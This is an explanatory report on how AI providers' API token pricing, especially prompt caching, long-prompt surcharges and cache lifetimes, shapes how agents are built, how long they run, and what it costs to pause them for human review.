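# How API pricing shapes which AI agents get built and deployed

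## What does a developer pay for when an agent runs?

An application programming interface, or API, lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies sell access to their models through APIs. A developer's software sends text to a model and receives a reply, and the company charges the developer mostly by how much text is sent and received. Many developers now use these APIs to build agents, programs in which a model works through a task over many steps. An agent reads and writes far more text than a chatbot does to answer one question, so text pricing determines much of its cost. Pricing may also affect which agents developers build and how closely people monitor them.

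### How an agent uses a model

Developers pay by the token, a fragment of text that the model handles as one piece. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts a token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, so a 1,500-word article comes to about 2,000 tokens. Models divide text differently, so the count varies. According to *Claude Haiku 5.5*, Anthropic's documentation for its small, cheap model, the same text produces about 30% more tokens than on the previous version, Haiku 4.5. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, measured about 25% more on one long prompt and called it a hidden price increase.

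An agent is a model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading the results until a task is done. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a person types a request, software on their computer combines it with standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends all of this text to the model. The model outputs either an answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it outputs a tool call, the software runs it, adds the result to the end of the text, and sends the whole text to the model again. This repeats until the model outputs an answer.

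A turn is one pass of the loop, in which the model reads everything so far and then acts or answers. (Bolin uses the word more broadly, for everything between a person's message and the final reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls.) A model only produces text, so the software around it, called the harness, has to open the files and run the tests. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, an explainer for engineers, lists the harness's jobs as executing commands, collecting outputs, managing permissions and deciding when the loop is done. A developer who wants the agent to ask before it deletes anything can set that rule in the harness, without changing the model.

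The context is all the text the model receives on a turn: instructions, tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. The harness sends all of it with every request because the model keeps no memory between requests. If the harness left out the file listing from turn three, the model couldn't use it on turn four.

OpenAI's API has an option that lets the harness avoid resending the old conversation. Bolin explains that Codex does not use this option, partly so that it can serve customers who do not let OpenAI retain their data. But sending less over the network does not reduce how much the model has to read. Google's Live API for spoken conversation keeps a running session, yet Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* warns that tokens from past turns "are re-processed and billed in every new turn". If an agent reads a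 long document on its second turn, the developer keeps paying for that document until the run ends or the harness removes it from the context. ByteByteGo's *How ChatGPT Optimizes its Agent Loop* identifies this repeated work as the main thing for engineers to reduce.

### The lines of the bill

Input tokens are the text that the model reads, and a person types very little of an agent's input. Giving one of Anthropic's models the tools to operate a web browser adds about 6,600 tokens of tool descriptions before the agent opens a page. Anthropic estimates that an average web page then adds about 2,500 tokens, and a research paper in PDF form about 125,000.

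Output tokens, the text that a model writes, cost five times as much as input tokens on all the models in the table below. Output includes reasoning, the working that a model writes out before it acts or answers, and developers pay for it even where they see only a summary. The effort level setting controls how much a model reasons, and so how many output tokens the developer pays for. Willison (2026), in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*, asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. With GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, this one-line request cost him 11.55 cents at the "high" effort level and 88.71 cents at "max".

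Caching lowers the cost of rereading. The provider charges a small premium to store the processed context (a cache write), then a fraction of the input price each time it reuses that context (a cache read). This works only if the new context begins with exactly the same text as the old one, which is why a harness adds new material at the end. If the stored context goes unused for longer than the cache lifetime, the developer must pay to process it again.

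Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to write text to the cache for five minutes, or twice the input price for an hour. Reading it back costs a tenth of the input price on most Anthropic models and a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5. On most models, caching a passage for five minutes and reading it once therefore costs 1.35 times the input price, compared with 2 times for sending it twice without a cache. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price to cache text for 30 minutes and 2.5 times for 12 hours. Google doesn't yet charge for cache writes on its Gemini 4 models, but in January 2027 it will start charging 1.25 times the input price on three of them (Neon, Neon Cyber and Hydrogen). On its Flash models, which are cheaper, Google charges for storage by the hour instead.

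Some tools have their own fee. Anthropic and OpenAI charge one cent per web search, and Google charges 1.4 cents after 5,000 free queries a month. Anthropic and OpenAI also charge for the text a search returns, as input, which often costs more than the fee, but Google does not charge for that text. For tools that run on the developer's own computer, such as a test suite, the developer pays only for the tokens that describe the tools and carry their results.

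The remaining charge is for the computer on which the agent runs code, which providers bill by time if they supply it. OpenAI's containers, which are sealed-off virtual computers, cost from 3 cents per 20-minute session with one gigabyte of memory to $1.92 with 64 gigabytes. Anthropic charges 8 cents an hour for sessions on Managed Agents, its service for hosting agents. It doesn't charge for time the agent spends waiting for a person's next message or for permission to use a tool, though the cached context may expire during the wait.

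In Anthropic's worked example, a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5, an older model, costs 70.5 cents, made up of 25 cents for 50,000 input tokens, 37.5 cents for 15,000 output tokens and 8 cents for session time. If 40,000 of the input tokens are cache reads, the total falls to 52.5 cents. This is a rather light workload for an agent. The example leaves out the charge for writing to the cache, and an agent with a context of 25,000 tokens would use all 50,000 input tokens in two turns.

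A more realistic bill comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models. Willison reproduces its costs for running a full set of tests on Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. The total was $2,407:

- $313 for answers
- $815 for reasoning
- $897 for cache writes
- $264 for cache reads
- $118 for other input

Google lists no separate write price for Argon, so the $897 is presumably for text the model was reading for the first time, charged at the ordinary input rate. On that assumption, the bill at Argon's launch prices covers about 2.6 billion tokens of cache reads, 0.5 billion of fresh input and 0.1 billion of output. Rereading old context accounted for roughly four-fifths of the tokens but 11% of the bill. At the full input price, those reads would have cost $5,280 and the bill would have tripled. These shares would differ for another mix of tasks, but it is hard to see how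 anyone could run agents at these volumes without the cache discount.

Two other options change the price of all these tokens. Batch processing halves Anthropic's token prices for requests that a developer submits in bulk and doesn't need answered immediately. Fast mode produces output more quickly but doubles the input and output prices of Opus 5.5.

### Current prices

These are the standard prices in early December 2026, in dollars per million tokens. Cache writes are for the shortest lifetime on offer.

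| Model | Input | Cache read | Cache write | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $4.00 | $0.20 | $5.00 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8.00 | $0.40 | $10.00 | $40.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | $4.00 | $0.20 | no separate charge | $20.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic), prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.125 | $0.50 |

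The Fable figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which gives no write price. The table's write prices for Fable and Haiku use Anthropic's usual multiplier of 1.25. Fable costs twice as much as Opus for fresh text and the same for cached text, so the premium for the stronger model shrinks as more of the context comes from the cache.

Prices like these do not hold for long. *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026) reported that both models went from $2 and $10 to $4 and $20 on December 1, as Google had announced weeks earlier. Other prices fell. *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Anthropic halved the price of cache reads on its mid-range Sonnet 5.5 in October. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at 20% less than GPT-6 Astra for input and output, and 60% less for cache reads. An agent that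 rereads a long history gains more from the cache-read cut than a chatbot does, and Willison called the cut "great news for longer running agentic sessions".

Models with the same prices per token can still cost different amounts to run. Argon and Opus 5.5 now have the same input, output and cache-read prices. Artificial Analysis spent $8,708 running its tests on Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. It spent $2,407 on Argon at "high" effort, which would have been $4,814 at Argon's current prices. Most of the gap must come from the number of tokens each model used, which price lists don't show.

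### Long, autonomous and lightly supervised

Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 advertises a model that can run "ambiguous engineering work for days" and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are agents that each take on part of the job. The page describes how long the agent works and how much it decides, but that doesn't mean it works unsupervised. A customer could still have an engineer review every change it makes.

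Length, autonomy and light supervision are separate properties of a run. A run is long if it takes many turns. It is autonomous to the extent that the agent, rather than a person or a fixed program, chooses the steps. It is lightly supervised if it has little oversight, meaning checks on the agent's actions by a person or another program, before or after those actions take effect.

Even oversight depends on more than whether a person is present. A program may screen every command during an unattended run, when no person is watching or expected to answer. At a checkpoint, the agent stops and waits for a person's decision, but that decision may be useless as a check. Willison quotes the developer Theo Browne, who asked GPT-6.2 Astra for a new level of the video game *Outer Wilds*. Two hours in, the agent stopped to ask which of two obscurely named video files a reviewer wrote its clips to.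 Browne complained that no user could possibly know.

A price can make any one of these properties cheaper without touching the other two.

A paralegal might load a case file of 600,000 tokens into Claude Opus 5.5 and ask questions about it all afternoon, reading each answer before typing the next question. Anthropic charges the same rate per token for long and short contexts on this model. Caching the file cuts the price of rereading it from $2.40 to 12 cents a question, as long as each question arrives before the cache expires. These prices make the long session affordable, but the paralegal still chooses every step and checks every result.

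An agent can be autonomous without running for long. Suppose a travel site uses Gemini 4 to answer customers' questions. The developer could allow one fixed search per question, or let the model decide what to look up and how often. Google doesn't charge for the first 5,000 queries each month or for the text they return, so at low volume, letting the model decide adds only the cost of a few more tokens. Each run takes moments, and the customer reads the answer before booking anything.

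Batch processing can earn a developer a discount for lightly supervised work even when the model chooses none of its own steps. A retailer that sends Anthropic 50,000 product reviews overnight, to sort complaints from praise, pays half price. Each review is a single request, and nobody watches the model work. A long agent session on Managed Agents would not qualify, because Anthropic excludes those sessions as "stateful and interactive".

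### How a price can change a design

Pricing shapes agent design most directly by making one design cheaper than another that would do the same job. Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 for longer ones. If one agent has an uncached context of 150,000 tokens, the developer pays 7.5 cents a turn for it to read that context. If two agents each read half the material, the developer pays 1.5 cents in total. This gives the developer a good reason to split the job, whether or not two agents do it better. On GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's rival to Haiku, the price does not rise until 272,000 tokens, so the same split saves nothing.

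Developers notice such things, at least when the sums are large. Willison quotes Drew Breunig on the arrival of Claude Fable 5, which cost far more than the models developers were using. Before it, Breunig writes, improving a harness felt like a waste of time, because the next model would make up for the problems at the same price or less. Fable was expensive enough that "we started to think about what work went where". This is one person's account, but it describes a higher price changing how software was structured as well as how much developers paid.

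A price change can also affect how much developers use models without changing which design is cheapest. Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth as much per token as Haiku 4.5, but about an eighth as much per page because it uses more tokens for the same text. A company that could afford to have a model read one in eight of its incoming emails can now have it read all of them. The effect on oversight is hard to predict, because the saving could pay for more unattended agents or for a second model that checks each action of the first.

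Default settings also affect what a developer pays. Willison found that Haiku 5.5 runs at medium effort by default and that developers can't turn its reasoning off. His pelican test cost 0.09 cents at low effort and 3.4 cents at maximum, about 36 times as much. A developer who never changes the effort setting lets Anthropic decide how much the model thinks and, within that range, what each task costs. Anthropic may also process a request anywhere in the world unless the developer pays 10% more to keep it in the United States.

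This route depends on developers leaving the settings alone, and finding out whether they do would take usage data from the providers, not just a price list. Developers seem most likely to leave a setting alone when changing it would save only a fraction of a cent each time, even if their agent makes the same choice a million times.

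## How do caching and context-length prices affect how long agents run?

An agent's harness resends the whole context on every turn, so each turn tends to cost more than the one before it. How quickly the cost rises depends mainly on the price of rereading old text.

### The cost of a run

Suppose a run lasts *T* turns. It starts with *s* tokens of context (instructions, tool descriptions and the task), and each turn adds *a* more, made up of tool results and the model's own output. The model reads *s* + *a* tokens on turn 1, *s* + 2*a* on turn 2, and *s* + *Ta* on turn *T*. Without a cache, the developer pays the input price *p* for every token every time:

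*p* × (*Ts* + *aT*(*T* + 1)/2)

The *Ts* term is the starting context, read once per turn. The rest comes from adding 1 + 2 + … + *T*, so it grows with the square of the number of turns. A run with twice as many turns therefore costs nearly four times as much.

With a cache, the developer pays the write price *w* once for each token. On every turn after the first, the model also reads back the previous turn's context at the read price *r*:

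*w* × (*s* + *aT*) + *r* × ((*T* − 1)*s* + *aT*(*T* − 1)/2)

A coding run of 100 turns on Claude Opus 5.5 might start with 20,000 tokens and add 2,000 per turn. Without a cache, reading the run's 12.1 million tokens at $4 per million costs $48.40. Caching cuts this to $3.48, of which $1.10 is for writing 220,000 tokens at $5 per million and $2.38 is for reading 11.88 million at 20 cents per million.

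If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 new tokens on each turn, output charges add $1, with or without a cache.

Caching makes long runs much cheaper, but their cost still grows with the square of *T*. Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026) derive the same quadratic growth in *The Harness Effect* and argue that a good harness can make it roughly linear by combining caching with shorter histories. A cache read on Opus 5.5 costs a twentieth of the input price on both turn 10 and turn 500, so only removing text from the context can stop the cost per turn from rising.

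### Why rereading is cheap

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, it computes numbers called keys and values for every token, which it uses when processing later tokens. When the model processes token 5,000, it compares that token with the keys of the previous 4,999 to decide how much of each one's value to use. A token's keys and values depend only on the text up to that point, so they stay the same when a harness adds text at the end.

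The provider can therefore store these numbers after one turn and load them on the next. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives this reuse as the reason for the discount. Reuse requires the new context to begin with exactly the same text as the old one. If a harness changes a word near the top, the keys and values of everything after that word change too, and the provider has to compute them again.

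Cache reads still cost the provider money. The cached data takes up memory, and in most designs the model still has to compare every new token with all the earlier ones. That work grows with the length of the context, so providers have some reason to charge more for long prompts.

Anthropic usually charges 10% of the input price for a cache read, but only 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.1. The larger discount could come from engineering or from commercial strategy, and the prices alone don't show which.

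### One long run or two short ones

A developer whose task takes 200 turns could run one agent to the end, or stop it after 100 turns and give the rest to a fresh agent. The table compares the input cost of the two plans, assuming that the fresh agent also starts with 20,000 tokens, including whatever it needs to know about the work so far.

| Model | One run of 100 turns | One run of 200 turns | Saved by using two runs of 100 |
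| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5, no cache | $48.40 | $176.80 | $80.00 |
| Opus 5.5, cached | $3.48 | $10.86 | $3.90 |
| Fable 5.2, cached | $4.58 | $12.96 | $3.80 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, cached, with long-prompt surcharge | $6.95 | $33.40 | $19.50 |

With caching on Opus 5.5, splitting a job between two agents saves $3.90 instead of $80. Somebody has to decide where to split the job, the first agent has to write handover notes, and the second may miss something the notes leave out. A developer might accept that to save $80, but a few minutes of an engineer's time would cancel out a saving of $3.90.

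As a percentage, though, the saving changes little: splitting cuts the uncached bill by 45% and the cached bill by 36%. The fresh agent could spend nearly 60 extra turns getting oriented before it used up the $3.90 saving, so a harness that splits jobs automatically and reasonably well would still save money. For a company with a million such runs a year, a saving of $3.90 per run comes to $3.9 million. Cheap cache reads remove most of the financial reason to end any one run, but a large operator still has good reason to automate the splitting.

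Without a cache, very long runs would be too expensive for most purposes. The example run would fill a million-token context after 490 turns, and by then its input would have cost about $1,000 uncached or $55 cached. Once the context is full, the harness has to shorten the history regardless of price.

These calculations are based on turns, which are only loosely related to hours. TechSpot reported that Ramp, a financial software company, ran Fable 5.1 for 38 hours on a machine-learning task, during which the model launched six experiments. An agent reads no tokens while it waits for an experiment to finish, but if the cache expires during the wait, the agent's operator pays to write the whole history to it again.

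### The September cut on Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1 and kept Fable 5's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but cut the price of cache reads from $1 to 25 cents (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

Anthropic estimated that this 75% cut in the price of cache reads would save customers about 25% on typical work and up to 45% on highly agentic work. If those are shares of the whole bill, cache reads must have made up about a third of the bill on typical work and up to 60% on highly agentic work, since 75% of a third is 25% and 75% of 60% is 45%.

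The formula gives similar numbers. At Fable's prices, with 500 tokens of output per turn, a run like the example would save 25% if it lasted about 15 turns, 45% if it lasted about 60, and 52% if it lasted the full 100, when the bill would fall from $17.13 to $8.22. The cut therefore saved a larger percentage on longer runs, whether or not anybody was supervising the agent.

Prices have changed again since then. Anthropic charges twice as much for fresh text on Fable 5.2 as on Opus 5.5 but the same for cache reads, so the input for the example run costs only 32% more on Fable 5.2. At 200 turns, the difference is 19%.

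### Surcharges on long prompts

Some providers charge a higher rate once a prompt passes a certain length. The Decoder's *Anthropic drops the surcharge for million-token context windows* reported that Anthropic had charged up to 100% extra for requests above 200,000 tokens and dropped this surcharge for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. As of March, Google still charged more above 200,000 tokens on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI above 272,000 on GPT-5.4 (Willison, 2026). Anthropic now charges one rate up to a million tokens on most of its recent models, but Haiku 5.5 costs more above 100,000.

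OpenAI kept its long-prompt pricing threshold for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a prompt of more than 272,000 tokens doubles the input and cache rates and raises the output rate by half. The higher rates apply to the whole request, including tokens below the threshold, so a prompt of exactly 272,000 uncached tokens costs $2.72, and one more token raises the price to $5.44.

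The surcharge probably still applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, but OpenAI's price list does not confirm it. The list doesn't mention long prompts for that model, but it also omits the surcharge for GPT-6 Astra, so the omission means little. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory, gives the old terms for the new model. Above 272,000 tokens, input and cache cost double and output costs one and a half times as much. OpenAI also warns enterprise customers that long context may cost extra, except in Codex when they sign in with ChatGPT.

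On those terms, the example run would cross the threshold at turn 127. On GPT-6.2 Astra, the input costs 12.8 cents for turn 126 and 25.8 cents for turn 127. Every later turn also costs double what it would at ordinary rates, so the 200-turn run in the table costs $33.40 instead of $21.71.

A developer can avoid this by shortening the history just before the threshold. Suppose that at turn 126 the harness replaces everything after the first 20,000 tokens with a 10,000-token summary, then continues to turn 200. The total is about $15, including the cost of writing the summary. This saves about $18, whereas the same summary would save less than $7 if there were no surcharge. Handing the work to a fresh agent has much the same effect.

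The surcharge limits how much an agent can hold in its context at once, but not how long the agent can work, because a harness can summarise the context each time it fills up. The surcharge also doesn't require a person to look at the work when that happens.

### How developers build around these prices

Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, strictly requires new text to be added at the end of the prompt. The harness that Ali and colleagues built there starts every prompt with the tool descriptions, standing instructions and conversation so far, all kept identical to the byte. Anything that changes between turns, such as the time or a list of files, goes at the end, outside the cache. In a best-case test that repeated an identical opening, the provider served 7,876 of 7,886 prompt tokens from the cache.

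Putting the text of a prompt in the wrong order can cost more than not caching. If a harness put the current time at the top of each prompt in the example run and still requested caching for everything, no prompt would match the stored text. The developer would pay the write price for all 12.1 million tokens, or $60.50, compared with $48.40 without a cache and $3.48 with a working one.

Tool descriptions usually come near the start of the prompt, so developers also have a reason to keep the tool list fixed. Changing it at turn 100 would mean writing almost all of the 220,000 tokens to the cache again for about $1.10, while reading them from the cache costs 4.4 cents. A developer who no longer trusts an agent with the delete command would do better to block it in the harness, which leaves the cache intact.

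LiteLLM, whose software connects programs to many companies' models, warns that rebuilding the instructions or the tool list in the middle of a conversation with Fable 5.1 now produces an error on Anthropic accounts created since August 31.

Separate runs can also share cached text if they begin the same way. OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT-5.6* (2026) quotes an engineer at the startup Ploy, whose agents all begin with the same 29,000-token prompt. Marking which parts to cache cut the company's uncached input by 28%, and a 30-minute cache lifetime let new runs reuse context from earlier ones. From the third use onwards, OpenAI's 12-hour cache, added in October, costs less than sending the text fresh. It benefits companies that start many similar runs in a day, even if each run is short.

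OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) suggests that developers often get caching wrong, or at least that OpenAI thinks they do. In August, the company gave them a dashboard that tracks how much of their input comes from the cache. In September, its tool for identifying why a request missed the cache became generally available.

### When shortening the history pays

Developers call it compaction when a harness replaces old history with something shorter. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, set out when it saves money. If compaction removes Δ tokens and the run has *N* turns left, the saving is

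*r* × *N* × Δ − (*w* × *L* + *C*) − *E*

Here *L* is the number of tokens that the provider has to write to the cache again, *C* is the cost of producing the summary, and *E* is the cost of any extra turns the agent needs to recover lost information. (Park and colleagues write *E* as a sum over those turns.)

In the example run, suppose the harness compacts the history after turn 100. It keeps the first 20,000 tokens, which are still in the cache, and replaces the other 200,000 with a 10,000-token summary. Reading the history one last time costs 4.4 cents, writing the summary costs 20 cents, and caching it costs 5 cents, for a total of 29.4 cents. Each later turn rereads 190,000 fewer tokens, which saves 3.8 cents. The savings exceed the cost on the eighth turn after compaction, provided the agent loses nothing it needs.

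Cheaper cache reads delay the point at which compaction pays for itself. The same compaction on Fable would have paid off on the fifth turn when cache reads cost $1, and on the fifteenth at 25 cents. The September cut gave developers less reason to compact an agent's history or to end the run. Writer's harness compacts only when the history reaches 80% of the space available. On a model with a million-token context, the example run would get there at about turn 390, long after compaction had become worthwhile on cost alone.

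Managing an agent's history can improve its performance as well as reduce its cost, which gives developers another reason to compact. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, first with its standard harness and then with compaction and retained reasoning switched on. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI switched on both features together, so the result doesn't show how much compaction contributed on its own.

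Much of the text that tools return to an agent can be removed. Park and colleagues found that the agent in their test runs referred again to only 27% of the tokens in its tool results, and never used 36% of the results at all. It is hard to know in advance which results the agent will need. They built software that sits between an existing harness and the model, removes text that is unlikely to be needed, and helps the agent find files in fewer steps. Across 200 coding and document-search tasks, cost fell to 77% of its original level and accuracy to 97%. For the longest runs, with more than a million tokens in total, cost fell to 67%. But between 17% and 29% of tasks became more expensive, probably because there was little to remove.

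Subagents are another way to keep text out of the main context. Suppose an agent is 50 turns into a 200-turn run and needs to search 60,000 tokens of files. If it does the search itself, the files stay in its context, and rereading them over the remaining 150 turns costs $1.80 on Opus 5.5. A subagent could do the search in its own context and return a summary. Writer limits such summaries to 8 kilobytes, or about 2,000 tokens, which would cost 6 cents to reread. The developer also pays for the subagent's run, but that context disappears when the subagent finishes.

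Park and colleagues traced which earlier steps each step depended on, and estimated that separating unrelated subtasks this way would have saved 2% of the cost of their shortest runs and 30% of the cost of their longest. But subagents can also multiply costs, since each one needs its own instructions and may repeat the others' work. Ali and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and groups of agents about 15 times as many.

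Finally, developers can have the agent do more on each turn. If the agent in the example makes two tool calls at a time, it needs 50 turns that add 4,000 tokens each. The total text is the same, but the input cost falls by about a third, from $3.48 to $2.28. OpenAI also offers a feature that lets a model write a small program to call many tools and filter their results outside the context. Rogo, which makes AI for finance, told OpenAI that the feature cut input tokens by 21% at the same quality.

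Saving money this way somewhat reduces oversight, because halving the number of turns also halves the number of times the harness or a person can look at a result before the model chooses its next action. The saving is also not guaranteed. When Park and colleagues told GPT-6 Luna to group its tool calls, it took 19% fewer turns but made extra calls it didn't need, and the cost rose by 2%.

### How real runs compare

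The example run is somewhat larger than an average real one. Park and colleagues analysed two public collections of sessions with two coding agents, Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The average session had 84 turns and 99,000 tokens in one collection, and 87 turns and 140,000 tokens in the other. A run of 87 turns that started with 13,000 tokens, about what Claude Code sends before the user's request, and added 1,500 per turn would end with close to 140,000. On Opus 5.5 its input would cost about $2.06 with caching and $27.50 without.

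Rereading accounts for the share of the cost that the formula predicts. In the public sessions, cache reads rose from 30% of the cost at the shortest lengths to 73% at the longest. In Park and colleagues' own benchmark runs, which were much shorter, they rose from 13% to 53%. In the example run, they are 53% of the cost, including the $1 of output, and in a 200-turn version they are 68%.

Bai and colleagues reached a similar result with older models. They had eight models attempt 500 real software problems four times each, all using the OpenHands harness. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads were the largest expense in every phase, from setup to final checks. Within a single run, the cost of rereading rose steadily, while sudden jumps came from new material, such as a file the agent opened or the output of a test. The formula assumes that new material is spread evenly over the turns, which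 isn't true of real agents.

A bigger problem with using the formula is that nobody knows *T* in advance. On average, the most expensive of Bai and colleagues' four attempts at a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one attempt used 30 times as many tokens as another. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a typical spread of only 1.34 times when an agent repeated the same task, so the 30-fold difference is a poor guide to an ordinary run.

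Asking an agent to estimate its token use in advance doesn't help much. When Bai and colleagues had models inspect each problem and predict their token use, the best correlation with actual use was 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low. Human experts' difficulty ratings also predicted token use only modestly.

This uncertainty about length costs money because later turns in a run cost more than earlier ones. On Opus 5.5, two runs of 100 turns together cost $6.95. If one lasts 50 turns and the other 150, the same 200 turns cost $7.95. A developer who budgets as if every run had the average length will spend more than planned.

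The extra tokens don't reliably improve the work either. Bai and colleagues ranked the four attempts at each problem by cost and found that accuracy rose a little between the cheapest attempt and the next one, then levelled off. The expensive attempts contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found something similar with newer models, where the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the median successful one. It also found that running tests after the last edit roughly doubled the odds of success. Extra turns therefore seem to help more when the agent uses them to check its work than they do in general.

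### How much depends on the harness

Developers choose the harness, so the habits described above matter only if harnesses differ in cost. Park and colleagues ran 100 coding tasks on several models with four harnesses. Claude Code and Codex easily cost twice as much as a bare program that gave the model one tool and no instructions, with little difference in accuracy. Much of the extra text in Claude Code and Codex was about the user's experience, such as how to lay out results on the screen.

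A long opening prompt matters most in short runs. In the example, the starting 20,000 tokens account for about half of the input cost in a 10-turn run, but only 14% in a 100-turn run.

Estimates of how much the harness matters vary widely. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* attributes 0.3% of the variation in success to the harness. In the same tests, the model Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task with one harness as with another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number with all three. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task, on a sample of 50. With one of its harnesses, the agent took no action in about two turns per task. Such turns also take up the time of anyone supervising the agent, who has to skim them to check that nothing destructive happened.

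Ali and colleagues tested the harness more directly by giving 22 office tasks to six models, first with Writer's old harness and then with its new one. The average cost per task fell by 41%, from 21 cents to 12, and the number of tokens fell by 38%, from 14,200 to 8,800. Quality was about the same overall. On the most expensive task, a multi-step research task, the cost nearly halved, but the quality score fell from 0.80 to 0.60.

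This is weak evidence about long runs. The average task used fewer tokens than the example run has in its context before the first turn. Ali and colleagues also priced every input token at the full rate, so the 41% doesn't include any benefit from caching. The figures are also hard to reconcile. 21 cents for 14,200 tokens is about $15 per million, which is the price of output alone for Sonnet 4.6, one of the more expensive models in the test, and agents normally read far more than they write. All the authors work for Writer, which sells the new harness, and they ran the old one only once.

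Writer's harness also ends any run after 50 passes of the loop and stops a model that makes the same failing tool call three times. On Opus 5.5, 50 turns of the example run cost $1.29 in cached input, so a developer who wanted only to avoid large bills could set a much higher limit. Without a limit, low prices make it easy to leave a failing agent running. OpenAI has offered a hard monthly spending limit since July, but it applies to a whole project or organisation, so one agent stuck in a loop could use up the budget and stop all the others.

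## What does it cost to supervise an agent?

When an agent stops at a checkpoint, its developer pays for the reviewer's time. If the reviewer answers slowly, the cached history may expire, and the developer then pays again to have the model process the same text.

### The price of a pause

Suppose the harness in the example run stops after every tenth turn and waits for a person to approve the next step, which makes nine pauses in 100 turns. With the five-minute cache on Claude Opus 5.5, answers that arrive before the cache expires add almost nothing to the input bill of $3.48. If every answer arrives too late, the model has to process the whole history again after each pause: 40,000 tokens after the first, 60,000 after the second, and so on up to 200,000 after the ninth. The developer then pays the write price of $5 per million for a total of 1.08 million tokens, instead of the read price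 of 20 cents per million. This adds $5.18 to the input bill, bringing it to $8.66.

A late answer costs more as the run goes on, adding 19 cents after turn 10 and 96 cents after turn 90.

Stopping every ten turns is within the normal range. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

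The reviewer also has less than five minutes to respond before the cache expires. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Prompt caching*, the cache lifetime runs from the start of the request, so it includes the time the model spends writing its response. If the agent takes four minutes to write a plan, the next request must start within about a minute of the plan's completion. A longer plan takes more time to read and leaves the reviewer less time to read it.

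A slow command lets the cache expire just as a slow reviewer does. The harness has to wait for an approved command to finish before it can send the result to the model, so the cache can expire even when the reviewer responds quickly.

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analysed a day of records from three deployed applications, including 35,037 sessions with a coding agent, and found that sessions spent far more time idle, with their state saved, than executing. The idle periods include time people spent thinking and approving actions, but also sessions they left open and might never resume, so the data doesn't show how often a late approval cost anyone money. *TraceLab* (2026) found that coding agents reused caches at high but imperfect rates, and suggests that providers could get better at deciding which caches to keep, or reload in advance, while an agent waits for a person.

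### Paying for a longer cache

Anthropic also sells a one-hour cache. Writing to it on Opus 5.5 costs $8 per million tokens instead of $5. Using it throughout the example run adds 66 cents and removes the penalty for pauses shorter than an hour. Anthropic recommends it for conversations in which the user may not reply within five minutes.

The table shows the total input cost of the example run with nine pauses, depending on how long each pause lasts. It includes GPT-6.2 Astra, for which OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens for 30-minute writes and $20 for 12-hour writes.

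| Model and cache lifetime | 2-minute pauses | 20-minute pauses | 45-minute pauses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5, five minutes | $3.48 | $8.66 | $8.66 |
| Opus 5.5, one hour | $4.14 | $4.14 | $4.14 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 30 minutes | $6.95 | $6.95 | $17.32 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 hours | $9.15 | $9.15 | $9.15 |

Astra is the more expensive model, but its shortest cache lifetime suits human reviewers better, because a reviewer can take 20 minutes to answer without adding to the developer's token costs.

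The one-hour cache costs 66 cents whether the agent stops once or 50 times, so a developer who has paid for it can add checkpoints without adding to the token bill. It can pay for itself with a single pause, since one late answer after turn 59 would cost slightly more than 66 cents on the five-minute cache.

The developer has to choose the longer lifetime before the pause, though. If a harness reads from a five-minute cache entry and requests an hour, Anthropic renews the entry for only five minutes. To get the full hour, the developer has to pay the one-hour write price for the whole history. OpenAI likewise charges the full 12-hour price to extend a 30-minute entry.

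A longer cache can also raise the bill. If each of the nine answers takes 90 minutes, the one-hour cache expires every time, and the developer pays $8 per million tokens to write the history to the cache again. Input then costs $12.56, compared with $8.66 on the five-minute cache. A developer whose reviewers usually answer the next morning would spend less by buying the cheapest cache and letting it expire.

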